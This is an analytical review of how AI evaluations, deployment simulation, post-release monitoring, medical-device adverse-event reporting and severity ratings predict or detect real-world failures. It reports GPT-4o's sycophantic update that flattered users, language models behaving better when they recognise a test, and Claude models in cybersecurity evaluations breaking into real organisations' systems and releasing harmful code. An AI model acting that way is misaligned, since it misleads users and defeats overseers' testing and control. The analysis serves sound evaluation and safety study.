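The closest comparison outside medicine is in software. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, and it counts a solution as correct if the code passes automated tests. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four people who maintain three of those projects to review 296 solutions by AI agents as they would any contribution. The maintainers did not know which solutions came from an AI.

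The reviewers accepted only 68% of the human solutions that the projects had adopted, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 68%. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the corrected acceptance rate for AI solutions was still about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. The reviewers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that had passed the tests. Some of the rejected code was merely untidy, but some failed to solve the problem or broke something else.

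METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of better work. They had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and try again. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. Benchmarks can also understate what agents can do. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests written for one particular fix can reject other valid ones, although METR found this in only one of the 27 problems it checked.

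*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, helps to explain when a score holds on new cases. Agents develop a solution using visible cases, and the benchmark then grades it on hidden ones. The three strongest models compared scored an average of 64 on the visible cases and 48 on the hidden ones. In tasks such as turning drawings into computer models, visible scores were 13 to 19 points too high but still mostly ranked the attempts correctly. Choosing the attempt with the highest visible score would have given 66% to 83% of the improvement available from a perfect choice.

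In other tasks, the hidden cases tested something the visible ones did not, and the ranking failed as well. On one task involving bearings, every attempt had a perfect visible score, so the score was useless for choosing between them. This resembles the sepsis model, where version 2 was better than version 1 everywhere but its false alarms varied fourfold. A test is more trustworthy for choosing between two systems than for predicting how often the chosen one will fail, and it is trustworthy for neither if it omits the conditions of use.

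*OWE-Bench* still compares one test with another, and METR's reviewers made hypothetical decisions about old problems. Real users add further variation, and rewording alone lowered several agents' scores in the Princeton tests. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that benchmark success often poorly predicts whether people learn more or make better decisions with a system's help. It is a position paper, though, and doesn't measure the gap.

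### Forecasting a language model's behaviour

OpenAI has compared forecasts of how often its models will misbehave with how often they do in use. Its method, which it calls deployment simulation, takes past conversations between users and an older model, removes the old model's reply and has the new model answer instead. OpenAI uses the rate of each kind of misbehaviour in these answers as its forecast, then measures the same rates in real conversations after release. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the company tried this on four models in the GPT-5 series, with about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at any data from use.

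When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. According to the researchers' post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release*, forecasts from deliberately difficult prompts, the more traditional kind of test, were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Testers choose difficult prompts to find out what a model does under pressure, so it isn't surprising that these prompts are a poor guide to ordinary rates.

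The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. The worst errors were close to tenfold. The advantage over other methods was less clear when the researchers included kinds of misbehaviour whose rate had hardly changed. A developer can't know before release which rates will change, so the 92% overstates how much guidance the developer would have had.

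A median error of 1.5 is good enough for many decisions, but not for a fixed limit on severe failures. If the limit is one in 100,000 and the forecast is half that, a tenfold underestimate would mean the true rate is five times the limit. The method also provides little information about the rarest failures. Even if all 1.3 million conversations had tested a single model and none had produced a failure, the rule of three would only put the failure rate below about one in 430,000.

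The forecasts are strongest for chat. An agent's behaviour depends on files, websites and other programs that the researchers have to imitate, which they describe as the hardest case. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* says the company has extended the method to agents with tools and already used the results in release decisions. Outside evaluators can rarely repeat the work because they don't have the conversations it uses. OpenAI has examined whether public chat data could be used instead.

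### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave better when it recognises a test, as participants in NIST's workshops warned. How much this matters depends on how often it happens. Let r be the share of test cases that the model recognises, a its failure rate on those and b its failure rate on the rest:

failure rate in the test = r × a + (1 − r) × b

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 3% of cases when it takes the user to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 40% of the test cases, the measured failure rate will be 1.8%, which is too low but still useful. If it recognises 95%, the measured rate will be 0.15%, one twentieth of the true rate.

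When a model recognizes a test, the results are therefore weaker evidence of how it will perform in use, and for some tests they could be no evidence at all. The effect is greatest for tests of conduct that a model can change, such as breaking rules or misleading a user. It is smaller for tests of ability, because recognizing a test problem doesn't solve it. It doesn't arise for a program like the Epic Sepsis Model, which only turns patient data into a score.

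The remedy is to make tests look more like use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models showed signs of recognising a test about as often in simulated conversations as in real ones, but at quite different rates in traditional evaluations. This makes sense because each simulated conversation begins with a genuine request. However, the researchers looked for these signs in the models' reasoning, so they could have missed a model that recognised a test without mentioning it. Models may also recognise a simulated file system more easily than a simulated chat.

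### What would settle the question

The existing evidence mostly comes from researchers who compared a product already in use with whatever its developer had published. In a better comparison, the developer would register a forecast before release for the measures that matter in use, such as sensitivity at a stated threshold and false alarms per 1,000 patients. It would also register the definition of a failure, the unit of counting and the margin of error it would accept. Independent researchers would then measure the same things in use and publish the result whatever it was. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 come closest to this, but the company checked them itself.

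For a sepsis model, such a study would not take long. To measure a sensitivity of about 60% to within five percentage points, researchers need

1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4/0.05² ≈ 370 patients with sepsis

At the Boston hospitals, where 3.3% of hospitalisations involved sepsis, that means about 11,200 hospitalisations, or four weeks of admissions. The researchers should choose the hospitals at random, because those that volunteer may be better at installing software. They should also run the model with and without local tuning. If the untuned model met its forecast at nearly all of the hospitals, the case for relying on pre-release tests would be much stronger. If only the tuned model did, hospitals would need to measure performance locally before switching on the alerts.

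Running the system with its alerts hidden from staff would keep the comparison unbiased, but only until launch. After that, staff who act on the alerts distort the ground truth. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) try to correct this distortion with statistical methods in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. Hospitals could instead introduce the alerts on wards in random order and compare deaths from sepsis on wards with and without them. That would also test whether the alerts save lives, which AUC does not measure.

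## Whether monitoring finds serious failures in time

A fault does more harm the longer it lasts, so the value of monitoring depends on how soon someone notices and corrects it. The evidence with the clearest dates comes from AI companies' published accounts of their own mistakes. Most of these accounts followed complaints from users. They leave out faults that nobody noticed, so they probably make detection look faster than it usually is.

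### A flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company started the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

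The update's scores on fixed sets of questions generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of other users, and the group seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and relied on the users' reactions instead.

Those reactions were a poor guide because people often like flattery. OpenAI had also begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this contributed to the fault. An operator who monitored only approval ratings might have recorded the fault as an improvement.

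OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery, let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good, and sometimes try a new version on volunteers first. The episode lasted about five days. That is quick, but outsiders can't judge whether it was quick enough, because OpenAI named mental health among its concerns and published no estimate of the harm.

### Small faults that an average hides

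Anthropic took longer to deal with three faults in the systems that run its Claude models. *A postmortem of three recent issues* dates the first to 5 August 2025, when about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers meant for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread requests across its servers made this worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests. By then there were two more faults, one that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and another that sometimes made the software discard the most probable next word.

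Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't tell these complaints from the usual ones and didn't investigate until late that month. Its benchmarks had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. User reports also conflicted, because people whose requests went to the wrong server were likely to have later requests sent there too, while others noticed nothing.

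A calculation with invented failure rates shows how well a small fault can hide. Suppose the model fails on 10% of ordinary requests and on 30% of those that reach the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the overall failure rate is

0.992 × 10% + 0.008 × 30% = 10.16%

An operator would need about 556,000 graded answers from before the fault and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting this rise at the usual 5% significance level. If 16% of requests were misrouted, the overall rate would be 13.2%, and about 1,600 answers from each period would be enough. An operator who compared the two kinds of server directly would need only about 60 answers from each, however few requests were misrouted. This is possible only if the log records which server handled each request and someone thinks to compare the servers.

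*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that complaints about Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, grew around the launch of a new model on 15 September 2025, although the main product metrics and the team's own use showed nothing wrong. In late October, the team changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware involved. They found that some older machines performed slightly worse, and removed them. They also found a bug, affecting fewer than 0.25% of sessions, that made the model switch languages mid-sentence.

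The Codex team found no single large fault. Part of the explanation was that users were running more sessions long enough for the software to summarise and restart them, which lowers accuracy. Some users also complained that tasks took longer, though response times had improved overall. Complaints can therefore be false alarms too, and this investigation occupied some of the company's best engineers full time for a week. OpenAI then set up a permanent team to monitor Codex's performance in use.

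### Similar faults in 2026

After its 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, continuous testing on its live systems and better tools for investigating complaints. Users still revealed the next set of faults, which were in the coding assistant Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes between March and April 2026.

| Fault | Began | Detected | Corrected | Duration |
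|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters users | 24 April 2025 | 27 April | About 29 April | 5 days |
| Claude requests go to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | After an investigation began in late August | 4 September, later on some platforms | 30 days or more |
| Claude inserts stray characters | 25 August 2025 | By 2 September | 2 September | 8 days |
| Claude discards the likeliest word | 25 or 26 August 2025 | By 4 September | 4 to 12 September, depending on the model | 9 to 18 days |
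| Claude Code reasons less by default | 4 March 2026 | Complaints began soon after | 7 April | 34 days |
| Claude Code forgets its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | By 10 April | 10 April | 15 days |
| Claude Code keeps its answers too short | 16 April 2026 | By 20 April | 20 April | 4 days |

Anthropic made the 4 March change deliberately, after its tests showed that less reasoning made the assistant much faster and only slightly less capable. Users disagreed about whether this was a good trade-off, a question that could not have been settled by a test score.

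The forgetfulness was an ordinary bug that got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and the staff's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for staff to reproduce. Weeks of testing had found no loss of quality from the instruction to keep answers short. When Anthropic later removed the prompt's instructions one at a time and used a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop.

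Anthropic said more of its staff would now use the same version as the public, and it would run broad tests on every change to Claude Code's standing instructions. It also promised to gradually release any change that might make the model less capable. It is too early to say whether these measures work better than the previous ones.

A slow response does little damage when a fault is harmless. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Staff measured the habit in November 2025 and didn't find it alarming. They traced its cause only after the launch of GPT-5.4, when GPT-5.5 was already in training, so GPT-5.5 had the habit too. When they split up the data, they found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of the mentions of goblins, because that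 personality's training had rewarded such metaphors.

In most of these cases, users discovered the fault because they could see that the output was bad. A wrong diagnosis is harder to spot, and people who have accepted bad advice are unlikely to report it. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which advice from a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians image-based explanations of the advice did not significantly protect them.

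### What adverse event reports reveal about medical AI

In the United States, reports of harm from medical devices go into an FDA database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports.

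Reports on AI devices left out basic facts more often than reports on medical devices in general.

| Missing information | AI devices | Medical devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

(The counts behind the 73%, 610 of 943, give 65%.) Without the date of an event, nobody can calculate how long detection took, so for about a third of the reports nobody can tell from the database whether detection was timely.

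The report categories also fit AI failures poorly. Each report counts as a malfunction, an injury or a death, and 91% were malfunctions. The two deaths in the sample were unrelated to the device, according to the reports. One injury report concerned a heart scan that wrongly came back negative, but the manufacturer found that its analyst, not the software, had made the mistake. Finer codes exist for the type of problem, but when Ren and colleagues sorted reports into the 27 top-level categories of an international scheme, a single category covered all software, including AI.

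Some errors can't be detected from a report about one patient. Babic and colleagues describe a program that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the program may still have been right, since one in five patients given that estimate should be healthy. If it gives the same estimate to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly wrong, but this is visible only when the 100 cases are put together. Cases must also be combined to find that a program works well on average but badly for one group.

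The database doesn't record how often people use each device, so a product may have many reports because it is dangerous, because it is widely used or because its manufacturer is conscientious about reporting. The glucose monitor had 275 reports, many of which described mistakes by users. A platform for monitoring patients remotely had only two, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of 266 reports on machine-learning devices in which 16% described actual harm, but the risk to a patient can't be estimated from that percentage without knowing how often the devices were used.

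Other countries' databases are no better. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20 of them and found that most don't mark which devices contain AI. Approvals, adverse events and recalls are usually in separate databases with different search tools, which makes it hard to follow a product from its approval to its failures.

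The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025) proposes adding two items to the reporting form, one for algorithmic stability (similar patients get similar results) and one for a shift between the patients in the training data and those the device now serves. The association also wants manufacturers to monitor their devices in proportion to risk, from periodic revalidation to constant surveillance, with set thresholds for further investigation and a duty to tell users how the device is performing.

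The new items would at least give AI errors a category. But the nurse or doctor who sees a bad result can't tell from one patient that the population has shifted, so the manufacturer would have to supply that information. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers do so every quarter and include checks on pairs of similar patients. Neither proposal would produce an error rate unless manufacturers also reported how many times people had used each device. The hospitals have an interest in having manufacturers do the work, but they are right that a buyer often can't see inside the product. Their proposal would exempt decision support software that the law doesn't class as a device because a clinician reviews each recommendation. The study of 457 clinicians gives reason to doubt that such review is enough.

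### When a correct alert looks like a false alarm

Even a hospital with complete records can misjudge a program whose alerts change what happens to patients. Suppose a program predicts which patients will need intensive care within a day. Of 1,000 patients, 100 would need it if staff did nothing. The program flags 80 of them and 120 others, and staff treat everyone it flags.

| | Nobody acts | Treatment prevents half of cases | Treatment prevents 90% |
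|---|---|---|---|
| Alert, then intensive care | 80 | 40 | 8 |
| Alert, no intensive care | 120 | 160 | 192 |
| No alert, then intensive care | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Recorded positive predictive value | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| Recorded sensitivity | 80% | 67% | 29% |

The program is equally accurate in every column, but it looks worse the more patients the staff save. If the developer retrained it on these records, it would learn that patients like those it had flagged were mostly safe, and might stop flagging them.

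A real decline can also go unnoticed. Starting from the middle column, suppose the program gets worse and flags only 70 of the 100 patients, while overworked staff prevent only a fifth of the flagged cases. Then 56 patients with an alert need intensive care, along with 30 without one. Recorded sensitivity is 56/86, or 65%, almost the same as before, and positive predictive value rises from 20% to 29%. But the number of patients who need intensive care rises from 60 to 86. The hospital should therefore track that number too, though it can also rise for other reasons, such as a bad flu season.

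The most direct remedy is to hide alerts for a random sample of patients and see what happens to them. To measure a sensitivity of 80% to within five percentage points, the hospital would need about 246 patients who go on to need intensive care, which means hiding alerts for about 2,460 patients. If treatment prevents half of the cases that the program flags, about 98 people would end up in intensive care who could have avoided it had their alerts been shown. Few ethics committees would accept this once there was good evidence that the alerts helped.

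A statistical correction harms nobody, but it depends on knowing how well the treatment works. If the treatment prevents half of cases, analysts who know this can correctly estimate that the 40 recorded cases with an alert would have been 40/(1 − 0.5) = 80 without treatment. If they assume it prevents 40%, they will calculate a positive predictive value of 33%, and if they assume 60%, they will get 50%. The hospital also has to record who received treatment and why.

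Clinicians can instead review the records and judge whether each flagged patient was getting worse. This takes a lot of their time, and knowing about the alert may influence their judgment, so the alert should be hidden from them. For some conditions, a laboratory test can settle the question if staff take samples before treatment starts, including from some patients without an alert.

### How often drift alarms are right

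Drift alarms that monitor only the inputs avoid the problem of altered outcomes, but little published evidence shows how well they work on systems in use. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a model used across the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for former US service members. The model's positive predictive value fell over time and its false positives increased. They also cite a study of a model for predicting kidney injury, in which drift was uneven and updating the model improved its performance. These studies are good evidence that performance declines, but they don't establish that an alarm would have caught the decline in time.

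Judging an alarm requires knowing how often it goes off when performance has not fallen and how often performance falls without an alarm. Suppose a group of hospitals collects 1,000 monthly checks of its programs, and 50 of them show performance below the requirement. The alarm went off in 30 of those 50 checks and in 95 of the other 950. Only 24% of the 125 alarms were correct, and 40% of the failures occurred without an alarm.

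As with the infection program's missed cases, a hospital that measures performance only after an alarm could calculate the 24% but not the 40%, so it also has to check some months without an alarm. The AI companies' accounts are similarly incomplete. The companies describe several faults that their usual metrics missed, but not how often those metrics raised false alarms or how many faults the metrics caught early.

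False alarms take up people's time and may also make them less responsive to later alarms. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that clinicians accept fewer alerts the more often they receive them. The staff who handle drift alarms may well react the same way, in which case a more sensitive alarm could lead to slower responses.

### Failures that come to light too late

Monitoring works best against faults that do a little harm many times, because the early cases serve as a warning. It can't prevent the first case of any fault, which is a serious limitation if a single case is a disaster.

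Anthropic had several such events in 2026, when Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems. They happened in tests of the models' hacking skills, not in a deployed product, but they show how long a serious failure can go unnoticed. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. The company began searching its logs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations it could reach hadn't noticed anything.

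The evidence had been in the logs for up to three months, and finding it took a day or so once people knew what to look for. Only six of the 141,006 test runs were involved, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, from January, which the company found only in August because the targeted search had missed a set of logs. The company then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

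In one incident, a model published harmful code that ran on 15 outside systems in the roughly one hour before the host site's automatic security removed it. A person who checked the logs every evening would have been too late. For actions like this, an operator has to rely on permissions and automatic blocks that work before the action takes effect.

Other severe failures are found late because the harm is slow or spread out. If a program misses a small tumour on a scan, the mistake may not be apparent until the patient's next screening, years later. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a health care algorithm that used past spending as a measure of need and so underestimated how ill Black patients were. No single score would have looked like a malfunction, so someone had to compare large groups of patients to find the error.

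### What would show that monitoring reduces harm

Sebin and Karaman Sebin conclude that there is still little evidence that governance processes, including monitoring, reduce harm to patients. They cite a review of 77 organisational frameworks for AI in health care. It found that many had limited real-world applicability and called for studies of their effects.

Monitoring can find more failures without preventing harm, as two studies of a language model in Kenyan primary care suggest. In the earlier study, at 16 clinics, reviewers judged the model's advice actively harmful in 115 of 1,469 visits (7.8%), and in 67 of these the advice reached the final notes. A monitor that counted harmful outputs would have raised an alarm. But a later randomised trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed within 14 days, and the researchers attributed no serious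 adverse events to the model. The trial doesn't prove that the advice was harmless, since its benefits may have offset its harms and 14 days is a short time.

A trial that compares harm directly would be a convincing test of monitoring. Researchers could randomly assign 200 hospitals either to measure their AI systems' errors continuously or to rely on complaints. If each hospital had a serious fault about once every two years, a one-year trial would include around 100 faults. At the end, independent reviewers would have to search the records of all 200 hospitals in the same way. Otherwise, the trial would miss faults that nobody noticed in the complaints group, and monitoring would appear to cause the faults it found. The researchers would then compare how long faults lasted in each group and how many patients they harmed.

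One way to test monitoring is to plant known faults in a copy of the system whose outputs nobody acts on, then time how long the alarm takes. A hospital could try a fault that affects 1% of patients, then one that affects only newborns, without endangering anyone. This would measure how quickly monitoring detects the faults that someone thought to plant, but not whether staff would respond in time to a real one.

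## Whether severity can be scored consistently and whether it changes the verdict

Severity weights, fixed limits and counts by severity class all require someone to judge how bad each failure is. If competent raters disagree, a system's score depends on who rated it. If the same system ranks higher with or without severity ratings, the ratings may not be worth the effort.

### Measuring agreement

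The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the cases rather than from the raters. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is excellent. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

The correction matters when most cases fall in one class. For *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), a study of medical language models, two raters marked whether each answer was harmful. They agreed on 82.8% of answers, but they would have agreed on about 78% by chance, so kappa was only

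(0.828 − 0.779)/(1 − 0.779) ≈ 0.22

Nearly all the disagreements were over garbled or evasive answers in Hausa to people describing an emergency. One rater looked for harm only in what an answer said, while the other also counted a failure to give urgent advice. The researchers resolved this with a rule that such a failure is harmful, though a rule like this can only resolve a disagreement that someone has noticed.

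### Agreement among experts

For *ERRORQUAKE*, 21 open-weight models answered 10,000 factual questions, and raters scored each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (a major fabrication) in steps of 0.5. Three people who rated 519 of the answers reached an ICC of 0.85 together, while pairs of model judges reached 0.545. The comparison is not quite fair, because averaging more raters raises the ICC. With r as the figure for one rater and k as the number of raters,

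ICC of the average = kr/(1 + (k − 1)r)

The ICC was 0.66 for a single human rater and 0.374 for a single model judge. By this formula, three model judges would reach about 0.64. The human raters also scored a sample that deliberately covered the whole range of severity, which makes a high ICC easier to achieve. The human raters were probably still more consistent than the models, but by less than the two headline figures suggest.

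Experts agree much less when they have different ideas of a good answer. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 answers by language models to invented messages about mental health. Even after a 90-minute session to align their standards, the intraclass correlation for severity of harm was 0.19 for a single psychiatrist's ratings and 0.41 for the combined ratings of all three. They disagreed most about answers on hallucinations and suicide, and least about those on attention deficit disorder.

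In interviews, one psychiatrist said the first question was whether an answer could hurt someone. Another thought a safe but cold answer could fail by driving the person away. A third stressed the user's culture and wanted the model to say it was not a professional. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such experts' ratings may give a score that matches nobody's judgement, and that adding raters would not help.

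The ICC may be low partly because ratings bunched at one end of the scale, which makes small disagreements look large relative to the small differences between answers. One psychiatrist's average severity rating was 4.73 out of 5, though the paper describes 5 as the best score in one place and as the most harmful in another. The ratings for severity and likelihood of harm also had a correlation of 0.91, so multiplying them would largely count the same judgement twice.

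Clinicians can agree on safety ratings even when the subject is as difficult as suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), three clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.77. They had only a few categories to choose from, which probably helped. But when two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

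A high agreement rate can also be misleading. For *First, do NOHARM*, three doctors rated each of 4,249 possible medical actions from 1 to 9, with 95.5% "concordance". Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 for the same action count as concordant, although 7 means leaving out the action could do mild harm and 9 means severe harm. The figure therefore measures agreement on what to do, not on how harmful a mistake would be. By a stricter standard, which allows one of the three doctors to differ by one point, they agreed on 84% of actions.

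The benchmark classes an error as severe only if all three doctors do. Suppose each doctor recognises a truly severe error 80% of the time, independently of the others. All three will do so only 0.8³ = 51% of the time, so about half of the severe errors will be classed as moderate and given a weight of 8 instead of 24. If one doctor's vote were enough, 99% of the severe errors would be labelled correctly, but more moderate errors would also be labelled severe.

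Raters must notice an error before they can agree on its severity. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, had professional linguists mark the errors in 600 translations from English into Russian. On average, one expert found only 47% of the errors another had marked, but 65% of the severe ones. The experts agreed on which of two translations was better about 75% of the time.

### Language models as raters

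Model judges are cheap enough to rate every failure, but their severity ratings can differ from people's. Sun, Chen and colleagues (*Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, 2025) asked 25 students and several models to score image descriptions that each contained one of four kinds of mistake. When the image was shown, students scored descriptions with the wrong clothing colour about 20 points out of 100 lower than those with the wrong age, whereas GPT-4o scored the descriptions with the wrong colour about 2 points higher. Only one model, Doubao, ranked the four kinds of mistake in the same order as the students.

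People's judgments of severity are not a fixed standard either. The students judged mistakes about gender the most severe, but participants in an earlier study with a slightly different set-up judged mistakes about colour the most severe.

In *ERRORQUAKE*, the judges ranked answers much as people did, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80, but they were too harsh. A manual check found that 33.5% of their "moderate error" verdicts were for answers that were correct or nearly so. In a pilot with 100 answers, they caught every answer that a person had rated 2.5 or higher, but flagged more than five times as many. (The published rates imply that there were only two such answers to catch.)

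Medical studies show the same tendency. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) compares how a clinician and two models graded the importance of 20 facts in clinical notes. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.63, but the clinician agreed on only three of the seven facts that the models called critical. In *CliniCIRCA* (2026), an AI judge ranked summaries of mental health records by their number of errors much as a human annotator did, with a correlation of 0.77. But it reported an average of 4.3 more errors per summary than the annotator, and the intraclass correlation, which measures agreement on the actual counts, was only 0.105. Staff can use such a judge to decide which summaries to check first, but not to determine whether a system meets a fixed limit on errors.

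Changing the judge can also change the scores. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study in which different models' absolute scores barely agreed (0.04 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), though each model was consistent with itself.

Models sometimes judge severity about as well as people do, especially when several models are combined. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of models came about as close to an expert panel's safety scores as a second human panel did, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.50. Popov and colleagues combined three models and found 82% of the severe translation errors an expert had marked, at about a twentieth of the cost of expert annotation. The combined models were slightly worse than the experts at choosing the better of two translations.

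In *First, do NOHARM*, doctors decide in advance how harmful each mistake would be, so the model doesn't have to judge severity. It only checks which actions an answer recommends. On that simpler task, the model's agreement with doctors (kappa) was 0.80, compared with 0.78 between doctors.

### Systems with the same error rate

*ERRORQUAKE* makes the boldest claim that severity changes the verdict. Of the 210 possible pairs of its 21 models, 85 had error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different severity distributions. The measure of difference is a slope borrowed from earthquake research. If N(m) is the number of errors with a severity of at least m, then

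log₁₀ N(m) = a − bm

Each extra point of severity divides the number of errors by 10ᵇ, so a low slope b means that severe errors are common relative to milder ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both answered about 58.6% of questions wrong, but DeepSeek's slope was 0.655 and Ministral's was 1.122. At those slopes, an extra point of severity would divide DeepSeek's errors by about 4.5 and Ministral's by about 13. The actual error rates do not support the inference from these slopes that DeepSeek is more dangerous.

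| Severity of at least | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 15.0% | 20.8% |
| 2.0 | 6.9% | 10.0% |
| 2.5 | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| 3.0 | 0.43% | 0.43% |
| 3.5 | 0.05% | 0.08% |

DeepSeek was no worse than Ministral at any of these levels. The slopes are misleading because the method fitted DeepSeek's to errors of 0.5 and above but Ministral's to errors of 2.5 and above. If both start at 0.5, Ministral's slope is 0.534 and the order appears to reverse.

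The figure of 85 pairs is also hard to check. The paper attributes it to human scoring, but the human study it describes covered only 519 answers. The paper also cites an appendix for a much larger set of human scores, but the appendix does not describe them. The model judges' scores give 31 pairs.

A simpler test, which compares how often models made errors of 3.0 or above, supports the claim better. It found significant differences in 58 pairs of models with similar error rates. On the full set of questions, for example, Gemma-3-4B was wrong 55.8% of the time and Mistral-Small-24B 56.4%, but Gemma made 371 errors of 3.0 or above and Mistral made 41. The slope method would miss this ninefold difference because the confidence intervals for the two models' slopes overlap. Gemma's figures may be less reliable than Mistral's, because the second judge often failed to score answers by small models.

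The study also failed several checks set in advance. Merging the nine severity levels into seven or five changed the order of the models, with rank correlations of 0.43 and 0.16 instead of the required 0.85. This is a serious weakness because the human rater in the pilot could reliably distinguish only six levels. Larger models seemed to have a higher proportion of very severe errors, with a correlation of −0.56 between size and slope among models of the standard "dense" design, but the correlation reversed to +0.84 with a common starting point of 1.5.

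Minor errors were a poor guide to the number of severe ones. The author used errors on easy questions to forecast how many errors with a severity of 3.0 or above each model would make on hard questions. The rank correlation between forecasts and results was 0.44, below the required 0.75. Only 4 of the 21 forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual count, and the other 17 were too low.

### Rankings by accuracy and by severe harm

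Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which mentioned something invented, such as a bracket system that doesn't exist. The share of answers with unsupported content ranged from 73% to 100% across models, largely because some models gave many more citations that the researchers couldn't verify. The share with errors that could change a treatment decision ranged only from 10% to 16%, and no two models differed significantly.

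The study reports that the two measures rank the models differently, but it had only a 56% chance of detecting a six-point difference. Its firmer result is that the overall rate exaggerated the gap between the models. Even that result depends on how the researchers chose to define a serious error, because the models differed significantly again under the broader definitions they tried.

Severity made little difference to how the models ranked in *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026), in which experts marked three models on five clinical tasks. The models met 80% to 90% of the trivial criteria but only 32% to 42% of the critical ones, and Claude came first on both. Because 108 of the 184 criteria were critical, the overall ranking was likely to resemble the ranking on critical criteria.

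*Thinking Like a Botanist* (2026), a test of how well models diagnose plant diseases, reports that raising the weight on safety from 20% to 50% barely changed the ranking. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), on cancer treatment recommendations, also reports a stable ranking, but its researchers changed each weight by only 0.05, which is much less than the difference between the weights that people who disagree about harm would choose.

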